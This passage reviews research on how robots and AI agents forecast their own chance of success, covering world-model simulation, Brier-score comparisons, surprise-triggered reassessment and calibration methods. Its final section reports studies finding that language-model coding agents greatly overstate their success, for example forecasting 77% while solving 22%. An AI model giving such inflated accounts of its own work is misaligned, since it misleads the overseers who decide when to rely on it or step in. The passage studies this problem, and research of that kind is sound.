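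Acharya and colleagues trained the forecaster on random actions so that it wouldn't be tied to one task or policy. The disadvantage is that a planner steers the arm into situations that random actions may rarely produce.

An operator may also want to know which starting conditions lead to failure. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, studied this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal before a pursuer catches it. They trained one decision tree on real episodes and another on imagined ones, then used both to predict real outcomes from the starting layout. The tree trained on imagined episodes was right 85.91% of the time, nearly as often as the one trained on real episodes (86.92%).

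However, these figures are inflated because one outcome was much more common than the other. When successes and failures counted equally, accuracy fell to 65.86% and 63.07%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Accuracy over 1,000 forecasts

To test the forecasts, Acharya and colleagues compared three models on Pusher and on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole. The recurrent variational model has a memory and produces varied futures. The probabilistic model also produces varied futures but has no memory. The deterministic model has a memory but always predicts the same future. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better), averaged over 1,000 forecasts per task.

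| Task | Recurrent variational | Memoryless probabilistic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, average | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| Cart Pole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Cart Pole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

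A constant forecast of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. The recurrent variational model beat this in every condition, but the deterministic model's average on Cart Pole was worse. The deterministic model forecasts only 0% or 100%, so each wrong forecast scores 1 and each right one scores 0. Its Brier score is therefore the share of its forecasts that were wrong. On noisy Cart Pole it scored 0.485, so it was wrong almost half the time.

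Beating 0.25 is easy if most attempts have the same outcome. If the Pusher arm succeeded from 90% of its starting positions, a forecaster that always gave 90% would score 0.09, about the same as the best model. The paper doesn't report the overall success rate. Its reliability diagram is more reassuring. The recurrent variational model gave a range of probabilities that roughly matched the observed frequencies, so it must have separated easier starts from harder ones to some extent.

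### Why the forecaster needs randomness and memory

At each step, the recurrent variational model combines newly drawn random numbers with the state, the action and its memory to produce the next state, so different draws lead to different predicted futures.

Forecasting a probability of success helps when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of success. A deterministic model that forecasts certain success has an expected Brier score of 0.40 (lower is better), while a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24.

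Memory helps a world model keep an imagined run consistent. Suppose a hidden setting makes the arm either weak or strong for a whole attempt, with equal probability. A weak arm moves the ball 1 cm per step and a strong one 2 cm, so after 20 steps the ball has moved either 20 or 40 cm. If the target is 35 cm away, the chance of reaching it is 50%. A memoryless model may imagine a weak arm at one step and a strong one at the next. The differences then mostly cancel out, nearly every imagined ball travels about 30 cm, and the forecast chance of success is only 2%.

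The results with hidden arm strength fit this explanation, since both models with memory did better than the one without. But the recurrent variational model can also represent two separate outcomes, such as the arm hitting or missing the ball, while the memoryless model predicts a single bell curve at each step. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from memory rather than this flexibility.

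### Separate models for planning and forecasting

Acharya and colleagues used a deterministic recurrent network for planning and the variational model for forecasting because planning with random predictions was beyond the scope of their study. Using separate models may also reduce the bias that comes from choosing the plan with the highest score.

In the earlier example, a planner chose the highest-scoring of 100 action sequences that all had a true value of 50, and the winning score averaged 75. A second model with independent errors would score the chosen sequence at 50 on average, because the planner's choice didn't depend on that model's errors. If the two models' errors were equally large and had a correlation of 0.5, the second score would average 62.5. A second model therefore corrects less of the overestimate when both models learn from the same recordings and make similar mistakes.

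The paper doesn't isolate this effect. That would require forecasting the same plans with the planning model and with a separate model of the same type, then checking which one overestimated success more. The deterministic forecaster did worse than the variational one, but it also lacked randomness, and its Brier score doesn't show whether its errors came from overestimating success.

In *Grounded in Contact* (2026), a deterministic model that chose how a real robot should pick up objects was overconfident. It predicted success for 12 of its 15 chosen picks, but only 7 of the 15 succeeded. This may be partly because the model chose its own picks, but a deterministic model can also be overconfident because it leaves out chance.

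### Adding uncertainty from lack of data

The forecaster's main limitation is that it covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, addressed this with an ensemble of variational models. They estimated epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the combined predictions minus the average spread of the individual models' predictions, which leaves the spread caused by disagreement between the models.

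| Pusher situation | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the unfamiliar states, as it should be, yet the agent forecast a higher chance of success there than in the noisy task. The paper doesn't compare these forecasts with real outcomes, so the 84.3% forecast could be accurate or far too high.

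An agent that forecasts its chance of success with several models should report how much they disagree as well as their average forecast. If five models all forecast 84%, the average is 84%, but it is also 84% if four forecast 100% and the fifth forecasts 20%. An operator who sees only the average can't tell these two cases apart.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to avoid treating uncertainty due to a model's limited knowledge as randomness in the world. They trained an ensemble of recurrent networks to predict whole trajectories, then trained a variational model on the differences between real trajectories and the prediction of a randomly chosen network. To make a forecast, the agent takes one network's prediction and adds a difference sampled from the variational model.

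The test used 250 Pusher scenarios in which the ball had to reach its target within a time limit. The new model had a Brier score of 0.072 with plentiful training data and 0.061 with a tenth as much. The earlier type of variational model scored 0.391 and 0.439, much worse than a constant forecast of 50%, although it had averaged 0.088 in the earlier study. The two studies defined success differently, but the paper doesn't explain why the earlier type of model did so much worse this time. A good Brier score on one version of a task may therefore not carry over to another.

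On a simulated drone carrying an unknown weight, the new model scored 0.190 (lower is better), rising to 0.245 with less data. The second score is barely better than that of a constant 50% forecast. The memoryless model scored 0.782 in the same test. Reversing each of its forecasts, so that 80% became 20%, would have brought its score to 0.218 or lower, better than the new model's 0.245.

One possible explanation is that the drone usually failed while the memoryless model usually forecast success. If the drone failed in 78% of scenarios, always forecasting a 22% chance of success would have scored about 0.17. The low-data tests used less data from the same tasks, so they don't show how well the new model forecasts in unfamiliar situations.

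### Training a network to predict success

In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024, revised November 2025), Valiente and Pilly added a small network to DreamerV3's world model and trained it on whether past attempts had succeeded. In Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, which allow 500 steps, the network's five outputs estimate the chance of finishing by successive deadlines 100 steps apart.

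The agent also uses these estimates to choose its actions. It imagines 10 steps ahead, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal state to raise the predicted chance of success, then takes the action its policy would choose in the adjusted state. This could help the agent find a better strategy. It could also produce an internal state that the network associates with success but that matches no real situation, a form of model exploitation.

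After training on ten Meta-World tasks, the MUSE agent had 20 episodes to adapt to each of ten new ones. It solved seven, while DreamerV3 solved none. MUSE's success predictions were 92% accurate with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 39% and 0.63 for DreamerV3's critic.

Valiente and Pilly scored predictions at every step, including steps late in an episode when success may already have been obvious, so these results don't measure forecasts made before the robot starts. The agent also kept learning throughout the 20 episodes.

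The comparison with DreamerV3 is also doubtful. A critic's value isn't a probability, so Valiente and Pilly counted any value above the median as a prediction of success. This predicts success for about half of all steps, even if the agent never succeeds. An AUC also requires at least one success, so it is unclear how the critic could have one if DreamerV3 solved nothing.

A second version of MUSE uses a language model to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. The language model proposes five continuations, a separate network scores each one's chance of success, and the agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring one. On 134 new tasks, the agent's success predictions were 60% accurate with an AUC of 0.66. After five practice episodes on each task, they were 85% accurate with an AUC of 0.93.

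Before practice, the agent succeeded in 84% of its test episodes, so a forecaster that always predicted success would have been right 84% of the time. Valiente and Pilly scored short stretches of each episode, which gives more weight to failed episodes because they last longer. If every failure ran to the 50-step limit, the paper's average times imply that successful episodes supplied about 77% of the stretches before practice and about 85% after it.

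Always predicting success would then have been more accurate than the network before practice and equally accurate afterwards. The AUC of 0.93 shows that the network had nonetheless learned to separate successes from failures. Its probabilities may only have needed recalibrating, but the paper reports no measure of calibration.

### Planning on a predicted probability

Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, trained a vision-language model to predict whether an action will solve a physics puzzle. Given a picture and a proposed action, the model outputs a probability of success and a written prediction of what will happen. It estimates the final outcome directly instead of simulating each step, although Xu and colleagues call it a world model.

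For training, the researchers used a simulator to find successful actions in two puzzle games, PHYRE and I-PHYRE, and paired them with an equal number of failures. When the agent plays, a separate policy proposes 32 actions, and a search similar to MuZero's chooses among them using the predicted probabilities.

The search includes some protection against misleading predictions. In three of the games, an action's score depends partly on the predicted success of slightly altered versions of it, which favours actions that leave room for error. In three games where small changes matter more, the model makes eight predictions with different amounts of randomness, and the agent subtracts 0.2 times their standard deviation from their average.

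The table shows how much the success predictor helped the best policy on four games that neither model had trained on.

| Game | Policy alone | Policy with success predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetix | 19.18% | 18.96% |
| Pooltool, within 15 attempts | 69.00% | 71.00% |
| Angry Birds | 45.61% | 47.06% |
| Cut the Rope | 17.05% | 21.20% |

The gains were small, and success on Kinetix fell slightly. In Pooltool, a billiards game, both versions failed on every first attempt. Xu and colleagues also tested four general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier without task-specific training. Using each model to predict the success of its own proposals never improved its results and usually lowered them.

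The paper doesn't compare the predicted probabilities with observed success rates. The predictions may well be too high, because half of the training examples were successes, but on PHYRE the best policy solved only about 15% of puzzles on its first attempt. Suppose a forecast of 80% is calibrated on the training data. If only 15% of the proposed actions succeed, and successes and failures otherwise look the same as in training, the correct probability is about 41%.

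This correction doesn't change which action has the highest predicted probability, so the predictor could still help the agent choose. But the correction matters when the agent compares a probability with a fixed threshold. ICPRL can end its search early if an action's predicted chance of success exceeds 80%, and inflated probabilities would make it stop too soon.

### What the two approaches need

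| | Simulating the attempt | Predicting success directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recorded states and actions | Attempts labelled as successes or failures |
| Needed for each forecast | The policy and a test for success | An observation and, in some systems, a proposed action |
| Changing the definition of success | Apply a new test to the imagined runs | Relabel the data and retrain |
| Main risk in unfamiliar situations | The imagined attempt differs from the real one | Patterns from past attempts no longer apply |

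Simulation is more flexible, but the model has to stay accurate for the whole attempt. The model can also learn too little about failure. *World Models Dream of Success* adapted a robot world model to a new scene using only successful attempts. The model's predictions then looked like successes for 65 of 71 action sequences that had actually failed. An automatic measure produced that count, and it was more lenient than human judges. On a set of 15 failures, it classified 13 of the model's predictions as successes, while most judges did so for 8.

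Someone or something must also judge whether the task succeeded in a simulated video. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its improved video predictions give more accurate estimates of policy outcomes. But it also states that when the camera's view is blocked, its models may generate or reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong.

A direct predictor avoids these long simulations but requires developers to collect failures as well as successes, though they may not need many. *VLAConf* (2026) first learns from demonstrations what successful attempts look like, then uses a small set of labelled attempts to convert that signal into a probability. This assumes that the labelled attempts resemble the robot's later ones. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor can still output a confident number, and an operator has no imagined trajectory to inspect.

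Developers can also combine the approaches by simulating each possible action and scoring the results with a trained predictor. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) used success predictors to choose actions this way, but needed access to the simulated environment. On a real robot, a learned world model would have to replace the simulator, so the model's errors would again affect the predictions.

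Both approaches can produce a forecast before the robot moves, but new observations may soon make it outdated. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) therefore presents a method that starts with a forecast from simulation and recalculates it when events differ too much from the model's predictions.

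## Robots that revise their confidence during a task and report it to people

Before a robot starts a task, it can forecast its chance of success only from its current model of the world. If debris then falls across the route, the chance of success drops but the forecast stays the same. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* measured how much this matters with a simulated delivery robot. The robot had to choose one of three destinations on a grid with craters, which damaged it, and dust, which made its movements erratic. The study compared choosing at random, choosing by a single forecast made at the start, and choosing by a forecast the robot could revise on the way.

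With fixed obstacles, the single forecast and the revised one did equally well over 100 attempts each, and both beat random choice. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, the revised forecast led to significantly more deliveries than the single forecast or random choice. But this was an easy version of the problem, because the robot's model matched the simulated world in everything except the new obstacles, and the robot could see craters from ten squares away.

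### Simulating again when something unexpected happens

Each forecast requires many simulated runs, so a robot that repeated its forecast every second would need a lot of computation. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a method that needs less. Before starting, the robot simulates the whole task several times, reports its confidence and stores the range of positions it expects to be in at each second. As it drives, it compares its real position with the stored prediction. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it simulates the rest of the task from its current position, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new confidence.

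To get the confidence, the robot ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and compares them with the lowest rank $z^*$ that the user will accept:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{U}{U+L}, \qquad U=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)\,P(z), \qquad L=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)\,P(z)$$

Here $P(z)$ is the share of simulated runs that end at rank $z$. $U$ grows as acceptable outcomes become more likely or further above the standard, and $L$ grows as unacceptable outcomes become more likely or further below it.

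(The 2024 paper prints a slightly different formula, which applies the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ directly to $U/L$. That can never give less than 0.5, yet the robot in the paper reports "very bad confidence", a label for scores below 0.25. Israelsen and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio first, which leads to the version above once their scale is converted to run from 0 to 1.)

This score depends on how far each run lands above or below the standard, so it isn't a probability of success. If half the simulated runs end 25 ranks above the standard and half end 5 ranks below it, $U$ is 13, $L$ is 2.5 and the confidence is 0.84. Conlon and colleagues label 0.75 or above "very good confidence", but this robot would miss the standard half the time. Acharya and colleagues used a version that counts only whether each run meets the standard. On the same scale, that version equals the simulated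 success rate, so an evaluator can check its calibration directly.

The trigger is a quantity called the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of everything the model considered less likely than what the robot observed:

$$SI(e) = \int_{\pi(i)<\pi(e)} \pi(i)\,di$$

where $\pi$ is the predicted distribution and $e$ is the observation. An index of 1 means that the robot is exactly where the model thought it most likely to be, and an index near 0 means that the model considered almost everything else more likely. If the model predicts a position of 5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the robot is at 4 m, the index is about 0.05. The robot calculates an index for each coordinate it monitors and uses the lowest.

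### Tests in simulation and with a real robot

Conlon and colleagues first tested whether the index changes when the robot runs into difficulty. A wheeled robot followed a fixed route, and they varied whether its model included the obstacles along the route. In simulation, the rough ground was a patch that halved the robot's speed and added noise, and in the laboratory it was a set of sandbags. The table gives the average index over 20 runs per condition.

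| Situation | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the model includes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index fell when the model was wrong and fell further when the robot got stuck. But if the model's predicted spread were right, the index for a single coordinate would average 0.5, and the lowest index among several coordinates would average no more than that. Averages near 0.9 mean that the model predicted far more variation in the robot's position than occurred.

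This makes false alarms rare but lets smaller errors go undetected. In their threshold experiments, Conlon and colleagues set a minimum variance equivalent to a standard deviation of 1 m. The space was only 4 m wide and 10 m long, yet with a threshold of 0.1 the robot would reassess only if it was at least 1.6 m from its average predicted position.

Those experiments compared seven thresholds, from 0, where the robot never revises its first forecast, to 1, where it reassesses almost constantly. Higher thresholds reduced the error in the reported confidence (correlation −0.75) and increased the share of the task spent on assessment (correlation 0.86). Checking the index took about 0.003 seconds, while each new forecast took about 46 seconds because it needed ten runs of a detailed simulator. These forecasts were practical only because the robot's 60-second limit for finishing the task excluded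 the time spent computing them.

Conlon and colleagues measured error by comparing each reported confidence with the one the robot would have given if it had run the same simulator at every step. A high threshold therefore brings the reported confidence closer to the simulator's latest forecast. If the simulator were wrong about how the robot handles rough ground, the measured error could be zero even though the forecasts were far too high.

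The paper also reports ten demonstrations with the real robot. When a cardboard box blocked its path, the robot reported very bad confidence, and a supervisor steered it around the box. It then reported very good confidence and finished by itself. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but not that they improve a team's decisions, because the supervisor was the paper's first author and there was no comparison without the reports.

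The demonstration also depended on the robot recognising the box, which had markers that the camera could identify. The robot then added a matching obstacle to its simulator before making a new forecast. Without that step, it would have simulated the same empty floor again and might have reported high confidence while standing in front of the box. A robot can use surprise to detect that its forecast is out of date, but the next forecast will be better only if the model changes too. The world model in these tests was a hand-built simulator. A learned model would need new training data, or some other way to incorporate what the robot has just seen.

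### Five sources of confidence

An agent can forecast a high chance of success because its plan is good or because its model is bad. Israelsen and colleagues separate these possibilities with a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which assesses five parts of an agent's decision-making.

| Factor | Question | Working method? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How far do the expected outcomes exceed or miss the user's standard? | Yes, from simulated runs |
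| Solver quality | How good is the plan compared with one from a trusted planner? | Yes, by comparing the two planners' total rewards |
| Model quality | Do the model's predictions match what the robot observes? | Yes, with the surprise index |
| Alignment with user intent | Did the agent turn the user's request into the right goal? | Not yet |
| Past experience | How has the agent done on similar tasks? | Not yet |

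Israelsen and colleagues developed methods for the first two factors and discussed the other three as open problems. Conlon and colleagues' surprise index provides a method for one of those three, model quality.

Separating the factors helps an operator decide what to fix. In one test with the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues gave the agent the best possible policy and simulated 10,000 deliveries. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the outcome score was negative on a scale from −1 to 1. A better planner couldn't have helped, because the difficulty came from the roads and starting positions. The score rose considerably on a map with more escape routes.

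Suppose the truck's model has the gang moving at half its real speed. Every simulated delivery succeeds and the planner finds the best route the model allows, so outcome assessment and solver quality are both 1. Only model quality can reveal the problem. If it fell to 0.05, the average of the three would still be 0.68, which Conlon and colleagues' labels would call good confidence. But the outcome score is worthless because it was computed with the wrong gang speed. Israelsen and colleagues allow the factors to be listed separately or combined into one number. Listing them is safer. If an agent has to give one number, low model quality should cancel the outcome score rather than be averaged with it.

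The surprise index is a limited measure of model quality because it covers only what the robot has already observed, so it would stay high until the truck met the gang. It also doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so a truck 2 km ahead of schedule can be as surprising as one 2 km behind. The return gap depends on how much each prediction error changes the value of the predicted state, which the index doesn't measure.

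### Checking the designers' assumptions

A robot can also correct its planner's forecast by learning from earlier attempts how wrong such forecasts tend to be. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start from the assumptions that designers build into a robot. A navigation program may assume that the camera image is clear, the obstacles are stationary and the wheels turn at the expected speed. The designers write a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each assumption during the task. They also add progress checkers that measure, for example, average speed and distance covered.

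The planner supplies an estimate $\bar C$ of the time still needed if every assumption holds. The robot then searches its past attempts for moments when the checkers gave similar readings. For each one, it looks up the ratio η of the time the robot really took from then on to the time the planner had predicted. After $t$ seconds, its estimate of the total time is

$$\hat C = t + \bar C\,\eta$$

Suppose 60 seconds have passed, the planner expects 100 more, and the limit is 220. Three similar moments have ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5, which predict total times of 180, 210 and 310 seconds. If all three count equally, the forecast chance of success is two in three. (The method gives closer matches more weight.)

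Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot navigating mazes, another in a grid world, and a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. In the maze task, runs with more violated assumptions took longer (correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 across four mazes). By halfway through the time limit, the forecasts separated successes from failures well in all three tasks. For the maze robot and the arm, which could see their whole workspace from above, alignment checkers gave useful warnings much earlier than progress checkers. The grid-world robot sensed only its immediate surroundings and took longer to discover that its assumptions were wrong.

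When the maze robot's camera suddenly became noisy after 60 seconds, the forecast based on alignment checkers fell at once. The forecast based on progress checkers took longer to fall because the robot had done well until then.

In another run, a damaged wheel sent the robot in circles. The alignment checkers detected the problem, but the robot kept predicting that it would finish in time. Its training runs had included wheel faults of up to 2 units, and this one was 4.5. The method always finds the most similar past moments, even if none is very similar, and here those moments came from robots that could still drive.

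A checker can also fail. For the first minute of one run, a person moved each block just before the robot arm could grasp it. The checker for moving objects didn't work, so the alignment checkers predicted success. Within about 40 seconds, the progress checkers correctly indicated that the arm would fail if the interference continued. Each of these changes was tested in a single run, so the results illustrate the method's weaknesses but don't show how common they are.

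The method also takes a lot of work. The maze robot needed about 1,100 lines of code for navigation and more than 2,700 for self-assessment. Some subsets of the checkers did nearly as well as the full set, because violations of assumptions tend to occur together. Designers also can't write a checker for an assumption they don't know they have made.

### Learning from each following moment

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (April 2026) trains a network to estimate, at each step, the probability that a vision-language-action policy will succeed in its current attempt. The network learns from the policy's past attempts, so the method doesn't need hand-written checkers.

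The obvious training method labels every step of an attempt with its final result. Suppose a robot has a firm grip on a cup, a position from which 90% of attempts succeed, but in this attempt the cup later slips. The label pulls the forecast for the firm grip towards 0. Temporal-difference training, which reinforcement learning has long used for critics, compares each forecast with the next one instead. For an attempt with history $h_t$ at step $t$ and result $y$ (1 or 0), it minimises

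$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2$$

where the next forecast $f(h_{t+1})$ counts as a fixed target. One step later the robot still has a firm grip, and the network has learned from other attempts that this usually ends well, so the forecast stays near 90%. The final result affects the last step directly and spreads backwards over repeated training. This makes the targets less noisy, although an error in a later forecast also spreads backwards, as it does in Dreamer's critic.

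The paper also proves that, when success is the only reward, the policy's value function is the forecast with the lowest expected Brier score at each step. Despite the earlier warning, these values can be read as probabilities of success, because success earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting.

The table compares the two training methods for one kind of predictor, a recurrent network that takes the policy's internal features as input. All figures are for tasks the predictor was not trained on, averaged over 21 ways of dividing the tasks. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark, and WidowX and Franka are real robot arms.

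| Policy and robot | Brier, final-result labels | Brier, temporal difference | AUC, final-result labels | AUC, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
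| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The Brier score improved in five of the six cases, but discrimination, measured by AUC, clearly improved in only two. With OpenVLA and UniVLA on LIBERO, the forecasts became more accurate on average but slightly worse at separating successes from failures. That difference matters to an operator deciding which attempt to interrupt, although the two measures don't use exactly the same forecasts, since the AUC uses each attempt's highest failure warning up to an early cut-off.

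The Franka result is also less impressive than the improvement suggests. Half the recorded attempts at each Franka task succeeded, so a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The original predictor scored worse than that, and temporal-difference training brought its score to 0.215.

Action probabilities taken directly from the policy predicted success poorly. On new tasks, the highest probability that UniVLA gave to its actions had a Brier score of 0.899 as a forecast of success and an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. A policy can give its next movement a high probability just before failing, or divide probability between options that don't affect the task, such as whether to open an empty gripper while the arm is moving. Predictors trained on the results of attempts using only these output probabilities were often competitive with those that used internal features. The method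 can therefore be used on a policy whose internals are hidden, but it still requires attempts labelled as successes or failures.

### What people do with the reports

Accurate confidence is useful to a team only if it changes what people do. Conlon and colleagues describe two 2022 studies in which robots reported their confidence to human operators before the task. In a navigation task where control could pass between robot and operator, the reports brought operators' opinion of the robot closer to its real competence, and improved their decisions and the team's performance. The reports also led to better choices about when to rely on the robot. The 2024 paper does not give the size of these effects. Conlon and colleagues also call for full studies with people to test reports that change during a task.

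Whether a miscalibrated report helps depends on how it is wrong. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 100 and a failed one is worth nothing. A supervisor can guarantee success by taking over, but this uses time worth 30, so leaving the robot alone is better only if its chance of success is above 70%. Half the deliveries are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. The supervisor knows the average chance of success but can't tell which deliveries are hard, and believes whatever the robot reports.

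| Report on easy deliveries | Report on hard deliveries | Supervisor takes over | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Always | 70 |
| 95% | 40% | Hard deliveries only | 82.5 |
| 99% | 80% | Never | 67.5 |
| 60% | 10% | Always | 70 |

Overconfident reports leave the team worse off than no reports. Underconfident reports do no harm here, but they leave the robot's ability unused on easy deliveries. A supervisor who learned to take over whenever the overconfident robot reported less than 90% would still get the full 82.5.

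Learning that rule takes experience, including failures the supervisor didn't expect. Conlon and colleagues cite evidence that such failures reduce trust and can make people less willing to rely on a robot later, even for tasks it can do. Verbal labels can make the rule impossible to learn. With Conlon and colleagues' labels, the overconfident robot would report both 99% and 80% as "very good confidence", and the supervisor couldn't tell the easy deliveries from the hard ones.

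## Language-model agents that predict whether they will succeed

A language-model agent reads a task, writes an action such as a command or an edit to a file, reads the result and writes the next action. Its learned knowledge of the consequences of actions is usually implicit in the language model rather than in a separate network for predicting the next state. This knowledge can also appear as text when the agent describes what it expects to happen. Its self-assessment is usually a stated confidence, such as "72%".

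Developers often have little choice but to ask an agent how confident it is, because companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal its internal state or the probabilities it gives to each word. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that this rules out many ways of measuring uncertainty, and that sampling many answers at every step is slow and expensive.

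A single confidence score doesn't show why an agent is unsure. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts look alike, or because it hasn't been told the size. Matsnev had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from how incomplete the request seemed. In household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, this made them better at deciding when to ask the user a question. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also separates an agent's chance of success from whether the task is feasible at all. For example, even a highly skilled agent can't edit a file that doesn't exist.

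### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if its designers never built one in. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent can observe the state fully. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

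$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer gets this estimate by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door. One goal is for the door to open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, and the other is for it to open more than $k$ times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the observer can tell roughly how often the door opens from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches goals.

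The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, they also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

An agent may contain a model in this sense and still be poor at judging itself. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows. A transition model predicts only what follows each action. To forecast success, the agent must also predict its own future actions and combine both kinds of prediction over the whole task.

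The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for a transition that happens 1% of the time can be about 2 percentage points, so the model may omit the event. Omitting an event such as a robot falling downstairs could ruin a forecast. The guarantee is weakest for agents that often fail. With $n = 11$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the permitted error for a 50% transition is 0.71, so any estimate from 0 to 1 satisfies the bound.

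### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' stated confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that need changes to about four files on average. A repair counts as successful if it passes the task's tests. The agents used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded.

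A separate copy of the same language model made each forecast. Before the agent started, the forecaster could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the work, it judged whether the finished repair was correct, in some cases with instructions to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
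|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after a standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

In the paper's best-known result, Gemini predicted 77% success in its standard reviews but achieved 22%. Its forecasts before starting the work were even further off, averaging 99%.

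Looking for bugs lowered all three models' average forecasts, but they remained far too high. In one task, an agent tried to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier, but its repair failed. The standard reviewer found the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for standard reviews.

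Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the models were biased towards their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own repairs 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about their own repairs and each other's, so this bias can't explain the main result.

### Lower confidence without better judgement

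The averages don't show whether the forecasts separated successes from failures. The next table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) and the Brier score (lower is better) for each kind of forecast. The last row is calculated from the success rates.

| Forecast | GPT: AUC / Brier | Gemini: AUC / Brier | Claude: AUC / Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.34 |
| After a standard review | 0.58 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.36 |
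| After looking for bugs | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.26 |
| Always the model's success rate | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.20 |

Forecasting 50% on every task would score 0.25, better than all nine of the agents' results. Combining the forecasts made before the work and after the standard review, by taking their average, lowest or highest, didn't beat 0.25 either.

Forecasts made before the work had a slightly higher AUC than standard reviews for all three models, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. But none of these differences was statistically significant, with only 22 to 35 successes per model.

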